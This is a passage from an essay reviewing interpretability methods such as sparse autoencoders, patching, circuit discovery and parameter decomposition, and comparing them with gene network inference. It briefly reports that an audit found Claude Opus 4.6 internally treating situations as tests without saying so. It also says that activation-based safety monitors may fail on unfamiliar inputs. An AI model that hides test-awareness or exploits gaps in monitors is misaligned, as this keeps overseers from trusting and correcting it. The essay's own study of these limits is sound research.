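*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) supports the argument with cases in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe is a simple model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so any structure these methods find must come from the inputs or from the network's general design. Some causal analyses had the same problem, so interventions do not fully prevent it.

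One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq is that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This test should expose structure that the network does not use at all, but it is less good at showing that a feature is the right one. If the network uses one direction and the analyst changes another whose cosine similarity with it is 0.7, a small change will still have 70% of the effect of an equal change along the direction the network uses.

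Guo and colleagues show that features chosen by observation can do badly in such a test. For four pairs of a language model and an SAE, they predicted how setting single features to zero would change the output. They made one prediction with a linear probe fitted to the recorded activations and outputs, and another with the gradient. Among features whose removal had an effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance, probably in part because it used only the final position in the text and so predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier positions.

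In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational ranking placed first hardly changed this probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after completing their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

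Other critics replied that SAEs are useful if they find understandable concepts, even if the network divides them up differently. For example, an analyst who has features for "red square" and "red circle" can combine their effects to get the effect of "red". Bushnaq answered that the same defence applies to the raw units, which describe the activations perfectly, and that a decomposition should show how the pieces fit together without the analyst having to work it out from later layers.

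Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the purpose. A feature for "husky on snow" may be enough to detect huskies in photos like those already collected, but it doesn't help predict what the network will do with a husky on grass.

Commenters also found an easy solution to the by-products example. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten units always points along the direction that the next layer uses. But calculating the gradient requires the weights, so this solution still needs more than activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq claimed that studying activations requires information about how the network uses them, not that it was hopeless.

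### Which methods the gene network result affects

Interpretability methods differ in how much of this extra information they use. The table sorts them by whether they could distinguish the snow network from the dog network.

| Information used | Examples | Can it distinguish the two networks? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | Probes, SAEs, natural language autoencoders | No | Correlated features |
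| Activations before and after a layer | Transcoders | No, if fitted only to the recordings | Correlated features |
| Activations and interventions | Ablation, patching, steering | Yes | Redundancy |
| Gradients | Attribution, Jacobian lens | Yes | Larger changes |
| Weights | Parameter decomposition | Yes | Choice of parts |

Methods that use only activations, including some of the newest, have the same weakness as methods that infer gene networks from observational data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation pattern into a text description and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions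 nevertheless revealed that the model represented some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly checked these findings with independent methods.

A transcoder learns a simpler function that predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers sometimes group transcoders with methods that study the network's computations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead class them as activation-based. In the husky example, a transcoder trained on the recorded values could learn 2S, 2D or S + D, much as the Lasso chooses arbitrarily between two transcription factors with the same expression profile.

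Interventions remove this ambiguity for the units that the researcher changes, but they require their own assumptions. *Position* (2026), which audited published studies, lists several assumptions behind patching, including that the chosen components cover every causal route and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant route. The published studies it cites did not state these assumptions.

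Gradients reliably show the effects of small changes without trial and error. The Jacobian lens, for example, averages gradients over many positions in a text to identify the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. They improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor results.

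Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple parts, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. Only a few parts should matter for any given input, so removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the removals that change the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, and used the results to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

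The gene network result does not apply to such a method, because the method does not have to infer the wiring. It still has to choose the parts, and the same weights can be the sum of many different sets of parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by linking each part to the activation features it takes as input or produces as output. The paper applies this to Qwen-3-8B, which is about 120 times as large as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Both methods also use recorded inputs to decide which parts matter, so they could miss a mechanism that none of those inputs triggers.

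### The field in late 2026

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the concern that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

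A lack of the right kind of data stopped biologists, but it cannot explain this difficulty, because Anthropic has every weight and activation of its own models and can intervene on them freely. The size of the models and the choice of variables are more likely causes. Goodfire's researchers are more optimistic about full explanations but pursue them differently. Cammarata wants to study the units directly, while Bushnaq and colleagues look for new parts in the weights.

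Lindsey describes tools that translate activations into text as the most promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. The gene network result applies to these methods more strongly than to most. This is less of a problem for monitoring than for explanation, because a monitor only has to detect signs of trouble, not identify the computation behind them. But a sign that is reliable on familiar inputs may fail on new ones, just as snow fails as a sign of a husky when the husky is on grass. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

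## Experiments on a microprocessor and on trained networks

The snow network and the dog network are invented, so they cannot show how often rival explanations occur in practice. Researchers have looked for such explanations in real systems whose workings they could check, such as the processor of an old games console and pretrained language models. Most of these experiments used interventions as well as recordings, so the analysts had more information than someone inferring a gene network from expression data alone.

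### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In 2002, Yuri Lazebnik criticised the methods of molecular biology by asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* made a similar point about neuroscience, using the example of a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually carried out this kind of experiment on a microprocessor.

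Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor. As with a trained neural network, they could record without measurement noise and change any part.

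Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. They applied standard methods from neuroscience to see how close the results would come to this explanation.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
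|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" | All the transistors are physically the same type |
| Relate each transistor to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences in a few | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
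| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about the computation |

They then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these transistors belong to simple parts, such as adders, that one game happened to need while starting up, though a naive analyst might conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors". The removals correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start, but not what those transistors did.

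The analysis closest to gene network inference used Granger causality, which tests whether adding the past of one signal improves a prediction of another signal based on its own past. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity in five regions of the chip. It correctly identified the effects of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and of the decoder on the status bits. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong, and missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when it ran Pitfall. Five regions are too few to estimate precision well enough for a comparison with the DREAM results.

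### Objections to the comparison

An obvious objection is that brains differ from processors, since neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and other brain regions can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording accept this, but reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small, deterministic and completely accessible. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a deterministic chip lacks the random variation that statistical methods rely on.

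The experiment also covered a narrow range of behaviour, because the simulation was too slow to record more than the start of each game. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that many of the chip's functions would not appear in such data, and that the removals might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The same narrow coverage hid the targets of RhaR in DREAM5, and it is a weakness of the data as much as of the methods. Jonas and Kording also describe their tools as "classic", so newer ones might do better.

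Jonas and Kording's study differs from gene network inference mainly in its goal. Network inference aims to produce a list of edges, while Jonas and Kording wanted to explain how the chip computes. They started with the complete list of edges, which was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but no available algorithm could turn it into an explanation. The study is therefore more relevant to trained neural networks, where the analyst also has the wiring but lacks the explanation, than to whether expression data can reveal a cell's wiring.

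### Attention scores as gene networks

Some researchers have tried to infer gene networks from trained neural networks. Geneformer and scGPT, foundation models trained on millions of single cells, treat a cell somewhat as a language model treats a text, with genes in place of words. Their attention heads calculate how much weight the model gives each gene when it processes another, and several studies have used these scores to identify candidate regulatory edges.

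Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested Geneformer's attention scores against CRISPR experiments. For each targeted gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with it, then by plain correlation, and used AUROC to measure how well each ranking picked out the genes whose expression changed.

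| Cells and intervention | Genes targeted | AUROC, attention | AUROC, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, knockdown | 280 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| RPE1, knockdown | 1,251 | 0.748 | 0.658 |
| K562, increased activity | 77 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Attention was thus no better than correlation in one test, clearly better in another and worse in the third. The much simpler method of ranking genes by how much their expression varies between cells beat both, with an AUROC of 0.881 for the K562 knockdowns and 0.866 for the RPE1 knockdowns. This ranking is the same for every knockdown, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It does well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, which is also why simple averages predicted unseen knockdowns so well.

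Kendiukhov next combined each gene's variance, average expression and share of zero readings in one model. The model's AUROC was 0.895 in K562 cells and 0.942 in RPE1 cells, and adding the attention scores changed these figures by less than 0.001. The advantage of attention over correlation in RPE1 cells therefore probably does not come from information about regulation. Attention seems more closely related to the properties that make a gene responsive in general.

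These results have limits. The genes that respond to a knockdown include indirect targets, so a score that identified only direct targets would look worse than it was. Kendiukhov also had no positive control, because no method is known to recover causal gene pairs on this scale. Finally, the results concern attention scores, while most of a model's parameters are elsewhere.

Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from Geneformer, after ranking all 324 by how well their scores matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links. Removing the 50 most "regulatory" heads lowered the AUROC for K562 cells from 0.704 to 0.701, which is not a significant drop. Removing 20 randomly chosen heads lowered it to 0.697, which is significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are causally less important than random ones.

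This conclusion seems doubtful. The changes are all tiny, and the order of the layers may explain the difference between them. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, which nothing in a later layer can affect. If Kendiukhov also scored the altered models on layer 13, that would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same. The heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers, so removing them may have had little effect on layer 13, whereas a random selection would include many earlier heads, which can affect it.

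### A map of the model and a map of the cell

Attention scores could be useful because they reflect regulation in the cell or because they explain how the model makes its predictions. The knockdown tests assess only the first use. Removing heads is an experiment on the model, but Kendiukhov again scored the results against knockdowns in cells, so it does not cleanly test the second. If a model has learned only which genes vary together, even a perfect explanation of how it uses those correlations will be a poor guide to regulation in the cell.

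*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide Geneformer's activations into features, removed 120 of these features one at a time, and recorded how features in later layers changed. This produced 52,116 edges between features. For example, removing a feature for DNA repair in the first layer strongly reduced a later feature for kinetochores, the structures that help separate chromosomes when a cell divides.

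These edges come from interventions, so they describe real effects inside Geneformer, at least for the 200 cells tested. Among edges whose features both had biological labels, 52.9% joined features that shared at least one label. This figure overstates the biological agreement, because some pairs share more than 100 labels and randomly paired features would often share one too. When Kendiukhov compared the model's predictions with knockdowns in real cells, the predicted direction of change was right in only 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

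The paper also compares the edges with an observational measure of which features tend to be active together. For three pairs of layers, 91–95% of the features that responded to a removal were also on the observational list. A random selection of features would have overlapped with the list about as much, because it included 89–95% of all 4,608 features in each layer, but Kendiukhov takes the overlap as validation of both methods.

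### Correct predictions with the wrong interior

Another approach is to build the biology into the network. In a biologically informed neural network, each hidden unit represents a pathway (a set of genes that work together) and receives input only from those genes. Users often assume that the trained weights show how much each gene matters to each pathway.

*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) tested this with a "teacher" network whose weights were known. The teacher generated noiseless data, and a "student" network with the same wiring trained on it. The student matched the teacher's outputs perfectly but recovered neither the teacher's weights nor the activations of its pathway units. The result held for classification, regression and survival prediction, and with different depths and biological structures.

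Suppose a gene belongs to two pathways, a network adds the two pathways' activations, and raising the gene's expression by one unit raises the output by 3. The gene could contribute 3 through the first pathway and nothing through the second, or 1 through the first and 2 through the second. The outputs are the same in both cases, so training on outputs cannot distinguish them.

The student network's task was harder than that of an analyst with recordings, because it had no access to the teacher's internal activations. Still, the experiment shows that knowing the permitted connections and predicting perfectly are not enough to determine a network's internal workings. This is another reason not to treat the Inferelator's accurate predictions as evidence for the individual edges it infers.

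### Eighty-five circuits for one small function

Interventions should narrow the possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how much ambiguity remains when an analyst can intervene. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

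They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a combination of logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

There can be so many interpretations partly because activations are numbers, while logical values are only true or false. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The unit computes OR if the analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Both readings describe the unit correctly, and the analyst can often interpret the rest of the circuit to fit either one.

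The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and searching for places in the network that could be carrying out its steps. They tested each candidate by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. This is a much stricter test than matching recordings, but 159 different mappings of the algorithm onto the network passed it perfectly, so being able to intervene does not guarantee a unique explanation.

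XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in an example based on images of handwritten digits. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once, up to four, had fewer. A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so these experiments cannot show whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

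Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. If it only has to predict the network's behaviour and let someone control it, several different explanations may work equally well.

### Rival circuits in language models

Studies from 2026 found the same ambiguity in pretrained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with GPT-2 and a standard test called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Chen and colleagues searched for small sets of connections that could do this with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

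This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both answered every example correctly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, since GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections in this description. Searches without the penalty also found circuits that differed. Across 20 such searches from different random starting points, the circuits had an average accuracy of 99.95%, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

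One very small circuit, with just three connections, had an accuracy of 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. An analyst who tested connections one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. (It is not clear why the second removal does so much damage, because the three connections form a single path that any one removal already breaks.)

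These results show that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task, but they do not prove that the intact model uses them all. A search through thousands of connections may assemble a circuit that works only when everything else is set to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that the rival circuits are active in normal operation, but one of their own experiments suggests that the ambiguity depends a good deal on the success criterion. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name. The overlap rose to 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, so the stricter criterion reduced the ambiguity without removing it.

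Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about small groups of neurons. Yavuz was responding to an example in Cammarata's essay, in which the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 specific neurons changes its answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random ones does not.

Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model favor the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

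| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In more than half of these cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where its preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because a small effect is enough to change an uncertain answer, and many groups of neurons can produce one.

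The study also found a group of 12 neurons in a fourth model whose apparent causal role was misleading. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the group's activations with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on their signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about a particular city, which a comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed.

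### What changes when the analyst's choices change

Even with one model and one task, an analyst must choose how to search for a circuit, what to replace the removed parts with, how to measure success and how large the circuit may be. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of these choices for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, using only options from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most to the computation and how widely the computation is spread.

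Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Two of these combinations, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

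Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and considered only which layers they pointed to, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, they differed in 38.2% of pairs. The methods therefore agree more often than chance, but not often enough for two analysts to be confident of agreeing.

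The circuits also varied greatly in quality. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest were correct on little more than half of the examples. Unsurprisingly, circuits that barely perform the task imply conflicting explanations of how the model performs it. Mahale's figures are therefore a better measure of how unreliable current practice can be than of how many good explanations exist. They also come from one model and one task.

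The way an analyst compares two circuits matters too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from a normal model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Overlap was also low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections instead of heads. Someone who reported only the first comparison could easily conclude that the models shared a mechanism.

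### Recovering a planted circuit

The most encouraging evidence comes from networks in which researchers planted a circuit. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known circuits. For each one, they assigned the steps of a simple algorithm to particular parts of the network. They then applied activation patching repeatedly during training. Patching a part with an assigned step had to change the output as expected from the algorithm, and patching any other part had to leave the output unchanged.

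They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks and scored the edges by AUROC, as in the DREAM contests. The best were ACDC, which tries removing connections one by one and keeps those that matter, and a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. These two did not differ significantly. A randomly chosen result from ACDC would beat one from subnetwork probing, an older method, about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand, were inconclusive about whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

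This shows that known circuits can help identify better methods, much as simulated networks did for gene network inference. However, all five methods use interventions or gradients rather than recorded activations alone. The planted circuits are also unusually easy to find, because the training penalises any contribution from the rest of the network. When Gupta and colleagues left out this penalty, which ordinary training also lacks, the assigned parts still behaved exactly as the algorithm required, but other parts affected the output too. Gupta and colleagues treat a method's failure on their networks as more informative than its success, because the networks are very small and perform only one task each.

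A good search method also needs a score that identifies the right circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the usual "faithfulness" score on ten of the InterpBench networks. The planted circuits reproduced 97–100% of the networks' answers on new inputs. Geng and colleagues swapped some of each circuit's connections for others, keeping the size the same, and checked whether the score was better for the version that reproduced more answers.

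The result depended mostly on what they replaced the removed signals with. With activations from other inputs, the score was wrong in at most 9.3% of comparisons between a planted circuit and an altered one. With zeros, it was wrong in up to 77% of comparisons for one network. They also compared circuits that discovery methods had produced for four tasks in pretrained language models. There, with activations from other inputs as replacements, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

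Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the test itself. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it performs well on the artificial signals. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors, the score was correct in 96. However, their measure of which circuit is better also involves replacing outside signals, so it is not completely independent of this problem.

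Sheng and Fu's proof tasks fall between planted circuits and ordinary language, because the researchers knew the rules of each proof but did not specify which parts of the network would apply them. They found components in the circuit for proofs combining two rules that were absent from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components from a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on the simple ones. An extracted circuit can thus identify components with a specific function, even when another method would have extracted a different circuit.
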